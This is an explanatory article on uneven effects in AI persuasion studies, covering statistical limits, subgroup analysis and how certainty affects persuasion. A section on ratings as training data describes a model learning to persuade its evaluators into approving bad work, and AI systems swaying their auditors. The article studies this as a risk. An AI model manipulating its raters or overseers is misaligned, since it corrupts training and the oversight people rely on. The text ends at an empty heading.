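# Susceptible subgroups and uneven effects in studies of AI persuasion

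## What does the average effect in an AI persuasion study tell us?

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers usually run experiments in which people talk with a model for a few minutes, then measure how much their opinions change. The main result is nearly always an average for the whole group. This average doesn't show how much the effect varied between people, so a few may have changed their opinions a lot while the rest didn't change theirs at all.

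AI persuasion matters for elections and advertising. It also matters for how companies build AI models, because they train models partly on people's ratings of what the models write. If a model could persuade its raters to approve bad work, training would reward it for doing so. Whether that is a serious danger depends partly on how easily people are swayed, and most discussions of that start with the average effect.

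### How a trial works

A good example is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments run in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. In these experiments, 19 models argued for 707 positions on political issues. The paper counts 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, and there were 42,357 distinct accounts.

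Participants join through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. After a short writing test and some questions about age, education and so on, they see a political position, rate their agreement from 0 to 100, and explain the rating in a text box. A computer then randomly assigns some of them to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation. The others chat with a model that the researchers have instructed to persuade them of the position using one of eight strategies, such as presenting many facts, telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. A conversation must last at least two turns and can last up to ten. On average, people stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, although they could have left after two turns and still been paid. Participants then rate the same position again.

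The average effect is the mean second rating of the people who had the persuasive conversation minus the mean second rating of the control group, who did not have it. If those means are 59 and 50, the average effect is 9 percentage points, or 9 points for short.

Studies need a control group because subtracting each person's first rating from their second would also count changes that the model didn't cause. People who answer the same question twice often give two different answers, and writing out their reasons might itself shift their views. Both groups do these things, so the effects cancel out when researchers compare the groups. Random assignment also means that, with enough people, the groups start out alike in every other respect, including those that nobody measured. Researchers still adjust statistically for the first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

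### How large the averages are

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found an average effect of 9.4 points across all the conditions they tested. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved them about 3 points more. Giving the models personal details about the participant added less than half a point. The researchers also used a machine-learning method to pick out the 500 conversations in which the combination of model, instructions and training looked most promising, and the average effect in those was 15.9 points. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

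These numbers are hard to judge without a comparison. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set a demanding one by comparing AI with skilled people who had money at stake. Across four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded, they randomly matched participants with either an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

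| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems' average effect was about 13 points. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and those who had talked with an AI gave almost 15 pence more, on average, than those who had talked with a canvasser.

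In another set of experiments, with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that recent models moved people further than standard campaign advertisements do (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). A shift of 10 or 13 points on a 100-point scale leaves most people roughly where they were, but it is large compared with the effects of other ways of changing minds.

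The effects fade, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they detected no effect on a new donation.

### Many patterns behind one number

The average effect is how much mean opinion would shift if a group of people like the participants had the same conversation. Describing the effects on individuals within that group requires a few more terms.

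The individual effect is the difference the conversation makes to one person's rating. It equals Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the rating the person would give after the conversation and Y(0) is the rating the same person would give without it. No one can observe this effect directly, because nobody can both have the conversation and not have it. The average effect is the mean of all the individual effects, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. The subgroup effect is the mean among people who share a trait measured before the experiment, such as having a degree. *Causal Inference* (2025), an overview of statistical approaches to cause and effect, defines it formally as E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], where X is the trait and x is its value in the subgroup.

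A moderator is a trait or circumstance across which the effect differs. In the 2025 experiments, starting opinion was a moderator. The average effect was 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the position and 9.4 among all participants, so the rest must have moved by less than 9.4 on average. In the most persuasive conditions, the initial opponents moved by 26.1 points. These results don't show that opponents are more gullible, because opponents also have more room to move towards the position. Someone who starts at 20 can move up 80 points, while someone who starts at 90 can move up only 10.

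A susceptible person is someone whose views shift more than most people's in response to a given conversation. The tail is the small share of people with the largest individual effects. Subgroup effects can hint at who is in the tail, but they are averages too. The 15.2-point effect among opponents could come from nearly all of them shifting somewhat or from a minority changing sides completely.

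Suppose that 100 people talk with a model and the average effect is 5 points. Then their individual effects add up to 500. Everyone might have moved by 5. Or ten people moved by 50 and the other ninety did not move at all. It is also possible that half of them moved 20 points towards the position and the other half, irritated, moved 10 points away from it. All three groups have the same average effect, and a report that gave only the average would describe them identically. (The second pattern does have a limit built into it. The scale stops at 100, so only people who would otherwise have answered 50 or below can rise by 50.)

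*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) shows how different patterns of effects can produce the same average. It uses sets of four graphs, each with an average effect of 0.1. In one graph the effect is the same for everybody, and in another it is zero for most people but large for a few. In an example from medicine, a doctor planning a trial expected a drug to raise the survival rate by 25 percentage points. Each patient either lives or dies, so among 1,000 patients this could mean that 300 would live with or without the drug, 450 would die either way, and the drug would save the remaining 250. The same figure would also fit a drug that saved 350 people and killed 100.

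The average also depends on who is in the study, which matters when applying a result from one population to another. If ten people in a hundred are susceptible but a study of a hundred happens to recruit only two such people, the second pattern above yields an average of about 1 point instead of 5, even with the same model and the same conversation.

### Ratings as training data

Companies use human ratings to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that people find useful. An evaluator is anyone whose rating of a model's output is used in that training. Often, the model writes two answers to the same request and an evaluator picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers to predict what evaluators will approve. The wider the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted probability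 that evaluators will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The training process, called the optimizer, then repeatedly adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher scores.

This procedure does not distinguish good answers from answers that evaluators wrongly believe are good. If some way of writing makes people overrate the work, the reward model can learn to score it highly and the optimizer will push the model towards it, even if no one, including the model, intends this.

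Evaluators are mainly either paid annotators or ordinary users. Annotators do tasks that a company sets, usually with written instructions, and the company can check their ratings against those of colleagues and drop people whose ratings look careless. Users press thumbs up or thumbs down during their own conversations. They have no instructions, choose when to rate, and may have been talking with the model for an hour about something they care about. Participants in the persuasion trials are paid strangers doing a short task, like annotators, but they hold a conversation about their own opinions, as users often do.

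Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested a small-scale version of training on human responses. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change a participant's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. For freely available models with little other training, this raised the average effect by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3 and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. For the large commercial models, the gain in persuasion was only 0.6 points. The procedure only chose among replies that a model could already write. Training that changes the model itself could have a larger effect, but this experiment does not show how much larger.

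### The argument from small average effects

Some people see the modest averages as a reason not to worry much about evaluators, because they think a model should have limited power over the judgment of those who rate it. To corrupt its own training, a model would have to get evaluators to approve of answers that they would otherwise mark down. Conditions in the persuasion trials are nearly ideal for changing minds: researchers instruct the models to persuade, and willing participants give them about ten minutes of attention. Even so, the average participant moves by only about 10 points out of 100. A model in ordinary training has no such instruction and often gets only a single answer, read by someone whose task is to look for faults.

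Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI systems beat human experts in persuasion studies but finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar conclusion but says only that it is probably true, and considers the current level of AI persuasion surprisingly hard to know.

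This support is weaker for evaluators than for voters, though. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that a big obstacle to mass persuasion is that people may not want to sit through long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot. But annotators are paid to read what the model writes, and users have chosen to. The fading of effects over months also offers evaluators little protection, because they typically give their ratings straight away, when the effect is largest. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) mention a related risk, that AI systems with aims their makers did not intend could sway the people who audit them. However, judging whether code works is different from forming a view about immigration, so a 10-point shift in political views need not mean a similar shift in code ratings.

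The more basic objection is that a modest average can include large effects on a few people, who may be the ones who matter. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, makes a version of this point about dangerous subjects, arguing that an attempt that seems to fail in testing can still influence vulnerable people the test never considered, and that even a low success rate is a problem when the subject is a serious crime.

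The same average effect can change many thumbs-up ratings or none, depending on how it is spread across evaluators and where they start. Suppose that evaluators would honestly give an answer 30 out of 100, and that they press thumbs up for anything above 50. If the answer's persuasiveness raises every score by 5 points, they all end at 35 and no ratings change. If it instead raises one score in ten by 50 points, the average effect is still 5 points, but those scores end at 80 and a tenth of the ratings flip. If the evaluators had started at 48, the uniform 5-point shift would flip every rating, while the concentrated shift would still flip only a tenth.

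## Can an experiment show how unequally people are moved?

An experiment can only partly show how unequally people are moved. A randomised trial measures the average effect well and can rule out some patterns of individual effects, but many other patterns usually remain possible, and recruiting more people does not narrow them down.

The control group supplies only ratings without the conversation, Y(0), and the treated group supplies only ratings with it, Y(1). That is enough to calculate the average effect, because the mean of the differences equals the difference between the means. But the spread of the individual effects depends on which Y(0) belongs with which Y(1), and the trial provides no way to pair them. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) explains that the distribution of individual effects is therefore unidentified even in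 a randomised experiment, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it.

### Limits on how many people moved

The problem is easiest to see with a yes/no question. Suppose 40% of the control group and 50% of the treated group support a policy, and both groups are so large that chance doesn't matter. Some people would support the policy with or without the conversation, and some would support it in neither case. The conversation would move others from no to yes, and the rest from yes to no.

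The 40% in the control group consists of people who would support the policy either way plus people whom the conversation would move away. The 50% in the treated group consists of people who would support it either way plus people whom the conversation moved toward it. So the share moved toward the view must be exactly 10 points larger than the share moved away. Nothing else in the results fixes either share, and both of these extremes fit them perfectly:

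| | Fewest people moved | Most people moved |
|---|---|---|
| Support it either way | 40% | 0% |
| Moved toward it | 10% | 50% |
| Moved away from it | 0% | 40% |
| Support it in neither case | 50% | 10% |

So between 10% and 50% of people were moved toward the view, and between 0% and 40% away from it. These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which limit how two quantities can combine when we know each only separately. If p0 is the share of support in the control group and p1 the share in the treated group, the share moved away lies between max(p0 − p1, 0) and min(p0, 1 − p1). *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) proves that, for yes/no outcomes, no method can get tighter limits from the same data. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an example from website testing. If half of the users shown the old version of a page click, and half of those shown the new version click, the change may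 have affected nobody or every user.

The upper end of the range is rarely plausible. Here, the conversation would have to turn every existing supporter against the policy and win over most of its opponents. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that only extreme cases reach the limits, but that randomisation can't narrow the range. A researcher who assumes that the conversation moves nobody away from the policy gets an exact answer, 10%, but that answer depends on the assumption as much as on the experiment.

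The range is even wider for the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who switch to yes among those who would otherwise have said no. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (Kaji and Cao, 2023) uses it as an example of a quantity that data can only confine to a range. In the case above, 60% of people would otherwise have said no, so the persuasion rate could be anything from 17% to 83%.

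Information about people's traits can narrow these limits. Suppose that half the participants are left-wing and half right-wing, and that support goes from 70% to 80% on the left and from 10% to 20% on the right. Overall support still goes from 40% to 50%. On the right, at most 10% of people can have moved away, because only 10% would have supported the policy without the conversation. On the left, the maximum is 20%, because only 20% don't support it after the conversation. So at most 15% of all participants moved away from the view, and at most 25% moved toward it. Kallus proves that the upper and lower limits meet only if the traits perfectly predict people's answers in at least one of the two conditions. The most useful trait is probably the rating that participants give before the conversation, since it predicts well the rating they would give afterwards anyway.

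Ratings from 0 to 100 require more complicated formulas. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the tightest possible limits, correcting a version that economists had used since 2010. These limits can sometimes prove that large individual effects exist. If 60% of the control group give a rating below 40, and only 45% of the treated group give a rating of 60 or less, then the conversation must have moved at least 15% of people from below 40 to above 60, a rise of more than 20 points each.

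A trial can therefore establish a minimum size for the tail when the effects are large enough, but it usually can't show how far the people in the tail moved. Kallus points out that the average effect among the worst-affected 10%, or any other fraction, generally can't be identified either. The same is true of the most persuaded 10%, because the mathematics doesn't depend on which direction counts as harm.

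### Comparing the spread of ratings

If the conversation had the same effect on everyone, it would shift all the ratings by the same amount and leave their spread unchanged. So one popular check is to compare the variance of the ratings in the two groups. Since Y(1) equals Y(0) plus the individual effect, the variances follow this formula:

Var(Y1) = Var(Y0) + Var(effect) + 2Cov(Y0, effect)

The last term, the covariance, is negative if people who would otherwise give low ratings tend to move up the most. It can then cancel the variance of the effect entirely.

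For example, suppose that half of a group would give a rating of 40 without the conversation and the other half would give 60. After the conversation, half of the treated group give 50 and half give 70. Perhaps everybody moved up by 10 points, or perhaps the people at 40 moved up by 30 and the people at 60 moved down by 10. In both cases, the average effect is 10 and the variance of the ratings stays at 100. In the second case, the variance of the effect is 400 and the covariance is −200, so the formula gives 100 + 400 − 400 = 100. The treated group's ratings are identical in the two cases, so no analysis of these ratings alone could tell them apart.

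Medical researchers have long argued about this. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) combined 169 trials covering 58,687 patients. On average, the drugs improved depression scores by about 2 points more than a placebo did, and the spread of outcomes was almost identical in both groups. Allowing for uncertainty, the drug group's spread could have been up to 1.02 times the placebo group's, which was compatible with a standard deviation of individual effects anywhere between 0 and 15.5 points. The upper figure requires the drugs to always work best for the patients who would have improved least on a placebo. If there is no such relationship, the standard deviation can't be above 1.5 points. Volkmann and colleagues concluded that a nearly constant effect was the simplest explanation, but accepted that they couldn't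 rule out the alternative.

Equal variances in a persuasion trial are weak evidence of equal effects. Unequal effects add variance, but a negative covariance between the effects and the ratings people would otherwise give can offset it. There is good reason to expect such a covariance in persuasion, because people who would otherwise give low ratings have more room to move up. In the British trials of 2025, initial opponents did move further than average.

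Unequal variances are better evidence, since a constant effect can't produce them except by chance. But the explanation may have little to do with susceptibility. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis* lists noncompliance among the possible causes, which in a persuasion trial could mean that some people type two words and leave. The limits of the scale also affect the variance, because ratings can't spread out much when most people are near 100. Small trials will also miss real differences in variance. Nestler and Salditt (2024), in *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests*, simulated a treatment that raised the variance by a little over half. With 50 people per group and bell-shaped data, even the best tests detected this only about a third of the time. With 250 per group, they detected it more than 90% of the time, so the largest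 persuasion trials have more than enough people for this check.

Some studies report quantile effects, which compare the two groups at the same rank. The effect at the 90th percentile, for instance, is the treated group's 90th-percentile rating minus the control group's. This difference can be read as the effect on people who would have ranked there anyway only if the conversation leaves everyone in the same order, an assumption called rank invariance. In the example with ratings of 40 and 60, the quantile effects are 10 points in both halves of the distribution, even if the individual effects were +30 and −10.

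However, quantile effects do contain some information about individuals. Kaji and Cao show, without assuming rank invariance, that averaging these effects over the lowest-ranked part of the distribution gives the smallest possible average effect on the people who would have given the lowest ratings. In the example, the people who would have answered 40 must have moved up by at least 10 points on average, and could have moved up by as many as 30.

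### Why before-and-after changes mislead

The difference between a person's first and second ratings includes changes that the model didn't cause, which is why trials need a control group. A histogram of these differences, including its right-hand tail, therefore doesn't show the model's effect alone. An appendix heading in Chen and colleagues' paper nevertheless calls the difference an "individual level treatment effect".

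Ordinary fluctuation in people's answers is enough to make some of them look highly susceptible to persuasion. Suppose that in an untreated group, the changes between people's first and second answers follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 2.3% of people will then rise by more than 20 points, or 230 people in a group of 10,000. (If each of the two answers separately fluctuates by 10 points, the changes have a standard deviation of about 14, and the share is nearly 8%.) Now suppose that a conversation moves everyone by exactly 10 points. If fluctuation again adds a standard deviation of 10 points, 16% of people will rise by more than 20 points and another 16% will move in the wrong direction, so noise alone will make one group look especially persuadable and the other resistant.

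Regression to the mean makes this worse. Someone who usually rates a policy around 40 may answer 20 the first time. Their second answer will probably be closer to 40, even if nothing has persuaded them. People who start with unusually low ratings therefore tend to rise, and people who start with unusually high ones tend to fall. A study that reports how far the initially strong opponents moved will count some of this drift as persuasion, unless it compares them with initially strong opponents in the control group.

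The ends of the scale also distort the histogram, because they limit fluctuation as well as persuasion. A person at 0, for instance, can only fluctuate upwards.

The obvious remedy is to draw the same histogram for the control group. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, a review of nutrition research, recommends this comparison as a screening test, though not as proof. Similar variability in both groups suggests that ordinary fluctuation explains much of what looks like individual response. But even a perfect match could occur because unequal effects and a negative covariance cancelled out.

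### Testing the same person repeatedly

A better way to separate differences between people from noise is to test each person many times. One person might have 20 conversations with a model on 20 unrelated issues. In ten of them, chosen at random, the model tries to persuade the person, and in the other ten it chats about something neutral. The difference between the person's average change in the two sets estimates how persuadable that person generally is. If the person's changes vary across issues with a standard deviation of 10 points, this estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points. That is precise enough to distinguish someone who typically moves by 30 points from someone who typically moves by 10, but not to distinguish someone who typically moves by 12 from someone who typically moves by 10.

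When many people are each measured repeatedly, researchers can fit a mixed-effects model, which divides the variation into stable differences between people and changes within a person from one occasion to the next. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* recommends such models where repeated measurements allow them. These models can estimate how much people differ in general even when the estimate for any one person is poor.

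Testing the same person repeatedly has its own drawbacks. The first attempt to persuade someone affects later attempts on the same issue, so each conversation needs a new issue, and the result is the person's average over issues. Someone who moves by 60 points on vaccines and by nothing on tax would look moderately persuadable. People may also get tired, or learn to recognise what the model is doing. Still, this design comes closest to measuring susceptibility as a lasting trait, which is what matters if the same evaluators rate a model's answers day after day.

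### Subgroups and their price

Most researchers use the simpler approach of testing whether the average effect differs between kinds of people. They record a trait before the conversation, such as whether someone has a degree. They then calculate the treated-minus-control difference among people with a degree, do the same for people without one, and subtract. The result is the interaction between the trait and the conversation. Randomisation makes treated and control people comparable within each subgroup, so the experiment identifies both subgroup effects. The trait must be measured before the conversation because a trait measured afterwards, such as trust in the model, may itself be a result of being persuaded.

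An interaction doesn't show that the trait causes the difference, because the experiment randomises only the conversation. If people without a degree move further, that might be because they are younger or had thought less about the issue.

Interactions also take large samples to detect. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculated how large in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). In a trial of N people, where half are treated and half have a given trait, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of ratings within each group. The interaction compares four groups of N/4 people each, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. Gelman assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, which makes the ratio of effect to standard error a quarter as large. Because standard error shrinks only with the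 square root of the sample size, restoring that ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

Suppose that the standard deviation, σ, is 25 points and that a conversation moves people without a degree by 12.5 points and people with one by 7.5. The average effect is 10 points, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two groups' effects, is 5. A trial with 196 people has an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, but a trial would need 3,136 people to have the same chance of detecting the interaction. The trial with 196 people has only about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and when the estimate is statistically significant, it will on average be more than three times too large.

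The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction, as Gelman explains in his 2023 follow-up of the same name. If the two subgroups move by 15 and 5 points, the interaction is as large as the average effect and requires four times the sample needed to detect that effect. If they move by 20 and 0, it requires no more people than the average effect does. So a trait that cleanly divided persuadable people from everyone else would be easy to find, as long as researchers had measured it and about half the participants had it.

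The second condition is the problem for the tail. If only 10% of people have the trait, detecting the same difference takes nearly three times as many participants as with an even split. If only 1% have it, it takes about 25 times as many. Trials with tens of thousands of participants can detect the difference in the first case and sometimes in the second, but most studies are much smaller. No sample size can make up for the absence of people who never take part.

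Researchers often conclude that two subgroups differ because an effect is statistically significant in one and not in the other. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls this a very common bad inference. An effect of 8 points can be just large enough to reach significance while an effect of 6 points isn't, and the 2-point difference between them may be due to chance. To show that the subgroups differ, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects.

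Testing many traits also makes false positives more likely. If a study runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, on traits that have nothing to do with persuasion, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Researchers can demand stronger evidence when they run more tests. They can also preregister the study, which means publicly recording which traits they will test, and how, before they see the data. Readers can then tell a prediction from a pattern that someone noticed later. But preregistration doesn't make a small study more precise. Gelman argues that when researchers find interactions by searching, the data are noisier than they realise, and an interesting lead may well be nothing.

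### How a causal forest works

Testing traits one at a time also misses combinations. For example, age and trust in AI might each matter little alone, even though older people who trust AI change their views a great deal. A causal forest searches for such combinations without a researcher listing them in advance.

The program starts by building a single tree from a random part of the participants. It looks for the trait and cut-off that divide them into two sets with the most different average effects, such as people over and under 55. It then divides each set in the same way, perhaps by trust in AI, and continues until the sets are small. Finally, it calculates the difference between treated and control participants within each small set. The usual version uses half of the participants to decide where the tree divides and the other half to estimate the effects. If it used the same participants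 for both, it would pick divisions that looked large by chance and report those chance differences as effects.

A single tree is unstable because a slightly different sample could produce very different divisions. So the program grows hundreds or thousands of trees, each using a different random part of the data and a random choice of traits. To estimate the effect for a 60-year-old who trusts AI, it compares treated and control participants, giving the most weight to those who most often end up in the same small set as such a person.

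The forest produces a number for each participant, but that number estimates the average effect among people with the same recorded traits, not the effect on that individual. Two people with identical profiles get the same estimate, even if one moved by 50 points and the other didn't move at all. The estimates are also noisy, so careful researchers rank people using one part of the data and check in another part whether those with the highest estimates do respond more.

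Individual effects can vary much more than the forest's estimates do. Kallus reports that the average effect on the worst-affected 10% of people is always at least as bad as the average for the 10% whose traits predict the worst effects. In a persuasion study, a forest can therefore give a minimum for how far the most susceptible people move. If the 10% of participants with the highest estimates move by 20 points on average, then the true top 10% move by at least 20 on average. They might move by far more, because some of the most susceptible people may have traits that nobody recorded.

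The forest's estimate also depends on which groups the experiment compared. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) combined four studies in which an AI argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. None had a control group without persuasion, so the forest estimated how much more a person would believe the theory after the AI argued for it than after it argued against it. A large gap could mean that someone is easy to draw into conspiracy theories or easy to talk out of them. The researchers also looked at each direction separately, but without a control group they could measure only before-and-after changes. They had registered the forest as an exploratory analysis in two of the studies, but hadn't preregistered combining all four.

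### Differences between studies are not differences between people

Reviews of persuasion research often report "substantial heterogeneity", which usually means that the estimates they combine vary more than chance would produce, not that some people are much more persuadable than others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. Each estimate compared how well a language model and a human persuaded people. On average there was no significant difference, but the estimates varied a lot. Their I², the share of the variation between estimates that goes beyond chance, was 76%.

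This figure describes variation among 12 averages. It would be just as high if all the participants within each study had moved by the same amount, and it could be zero even if individuals varied enormously, as long as each study had a similar mix of people. The studies used different models, topics and formats, and those differences together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this number may be inflated, because they had only 12 estimates with which to fit five coefficients. The tie between humans and AI is also out of date, since the search for studies ended in May 2025 and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the larger trials of 2026 described above, AI systems clearly beat even elite debaters.

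### When people shape their own treatment

People given a pill or a printed leaflet all get roughly the same treatment, but participants in a conversation with an AI help to write theirs. Fresh and Shin (2026) work out the consequences in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* In their example, researchers randomly assign people, including a therapist and an internet troll, to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist calms the chatbot down, while the troll insults it and gets insulted back. They have the same assignment but very different conversations, and the reasons for the difference may also affect the opinions that the researchers want to measure.

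Random assignment still identifies the average effect of being assigned to a particular chatbot, but identifying the effect of the conversation that took place, or of anything in it, requires further assumptions. This complicates the idea of susceptibility, which means how far people move in response to the same conversation. Participants in these trials share a model and a set of instructions, but each has a different conversation. If graduates move less than other people, they may be better at resisting the same arguments, or they may ask harder questions and get weaker answers, or stop earlier. Since a model's wording is usually partly random, even the same person could have had a more convincing conversation on another day.

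The fact that participants shape their own conversations may not matter much if the question is whether a model will sway its evaluators, because evaluators who chat with a model do the same. The relevant measure is then the total effect of putting this kind of person in front of this kind of model. Their influence on the conversation matters a great deal, however, for explaining why some people move further or which techniques work on them. Chen and colleagues, for example, found that ratings rose more in conversations where the model called on people to act, and less where it was argumentative. Arguing may put people off, but people who already resist the model may also cause it to argue more.

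Fresh and Shin suggest making the random choice during the conversation. For example, at the fourth turn a computer could pick at random between a message with statistics and one with a personal story, regardless of what the participant has said. That identifies the effect of the message at that point for people whose conversations reach it. Researchers could also restrict both sides to a fixed menu of replies, so that the same exchanges occur many times and are easier to compare, though this makes the conversation less realistic. Giving everyone the same written text would remove the problem completely, but the study would then measure how people respond to reading, which moved them less than conversation did in the 2025 trials.

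## Do certainty and trust in AI decide how far someone moves?

People who are sure of an answer are less likely to give it up after talking with an AI model. Trust matters too, but it is harder to measure. Questionnaires about trust in AI predict persuasion in some studies and not in others, and people often follow an adviser they rate as unreliable.

### A simple model of updating

Suppose someone starts with one view, hears an argument for another, and settles somewhere between the two. Let p be the weight they give their prior view, which reflects their certainty, and let s be the weight they give the source, which reflects their trust in it. Then:

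shift = s/(p + s) × gap

The gap is the distance between a person's prior view and the view the message argues for. The fraction s/(p + s) is the share of the gap the person closes, so someone who gives the prior view and the message equal weight moves halfway. Statisticians use the same rule to combine two measurements of different precision.

With a gap of 50 points, the model gives these shifts:

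| Person | p | s | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, distrustful | 1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Certain, trusting | 1 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Unsure, distrustful | 0.25 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Unsure, trusting | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |

Extra trust adds about 8 points for someone who is certain and 17 for someone who is unsure, so people with both traits move much more than people with only one. If a fifth of people are unsure, a fifth are trusting, and the two traits are unrelated, the average effect is between 5 and 6 points. Unsure people move by about 12 points on average and trusting people by 13, which looks like a moderate difference between subgroups, but the 4% who are both unsure and trusting move by 25.

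One of several problems with the model is that it treats certainty as separate from the gap between a person's view and the message's. Confident people often hold extreme views and so have more room to move. For example, suppose one person rates a policy at 10 out of 100 with certainty p = 1, and another rates it at 60 with p = 0.5. Both hear a message arguing for 100 and give it a weight of 0.25. The first person moves by 18 points and the second by about 13, even though the first is twice as certain.

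The model also assumes that people decide how much to trust the source before they hear its message. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. If a larger disagreement lowers trust, a more extreme message could produce a smaller shift. The model also cannot represent people who move away from the message, because the share of the gap that someone moves always lies between 0 and 1.

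Nobody observes p or s directly. Almost any shift towards the message will fit some pair of values, so the model is useful only if researchers can measure or change certainty and trust independently of the shift.

### Certainty about questions with a right answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. (The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting.) Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

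Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed the models to lie. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, never or half the time, depending on the participant's group. The main results come from the fifth conversation, in which the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

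In all four experiments, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the adviser's. The difference is clearest among people who never learned whether the adviser had been right. In the second experiment, their last conversation was about a question on which participants averaged only 23% confidence, and 89% of them switched. In the third, it was about the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and 44% of those who talked with the model still switched to the wrong answer.

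Some of this difference would exist without any persuasion, because a person who is guessing may guess differently the second time. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of such a switch as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's initial confidence, so it falls from 50% for someone with no confidence to zero for someone who is certain. The formula gives about 38% for the unsure group and 3% for the sure one. By this estimate, the adviser added roughly 50 points to the switching rate among unsure people and 41 among sure people, a much smaller difference than in the raw figures. The formula is an assumption, though, since no group answered the questions a second time without advice.

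Jones and colleagues also measured how far people moved along a 100-point scale that runs from complete confidence in their own answer to complete confidence in the adviser's. Unsure people moved by about 45 points and sure people by about 38. These distances were similar because the sure people started 97 points from the adviser's end of the scale, while the unsure people started only about 61 points away. As the updating model predicts, certainty reduced the share of the gap that people covered, from 73% in the unsure group to 39% in the sure group.

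The two experiments compared here were run at different times. In the third experiment, the last argument always supported a wrong answer, while in the second it supported the right answer about half the time. Choosing the question on which someone was most confident also tends to select a rating that was unusually high that day, so some of the later fall is regression to the mean. Participants in both experiments were psychology students at one American university, and they earned nothing extra for being right.

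Certainty made people harder to persuade, especially when they were right. To test whether true arguments persuade more than false ones, the researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its truthfulness didn't depend on its record. True arguments succeeded about 1 percentage point more often than false ones among people who were 50% confident, and about 17 points more often among those who were 90% confident. The larger advantage came almost entirely from people who had the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted chance of talking them out of it fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who had the wrong answer, the chance of correcting them fell only from 83% to 77%.

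A plausible explanation is that people who are confidently right often know why they are right and can use that knowledge against a false argument, while people who are confidently wrong have less knowledge to draw on. In the third experiment, some participants received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. True answers had no advantage among these participants, which suggests that the advantage depends on hearing the reasoning.

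Being both confident and right offers limited protection. Participants gave 90% confidence or more to only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong, so about one answer in nine was both. An evaluator who asks a model about an unfamiliar subject will rarely be confident and right.

### Feedback on whether the model was right

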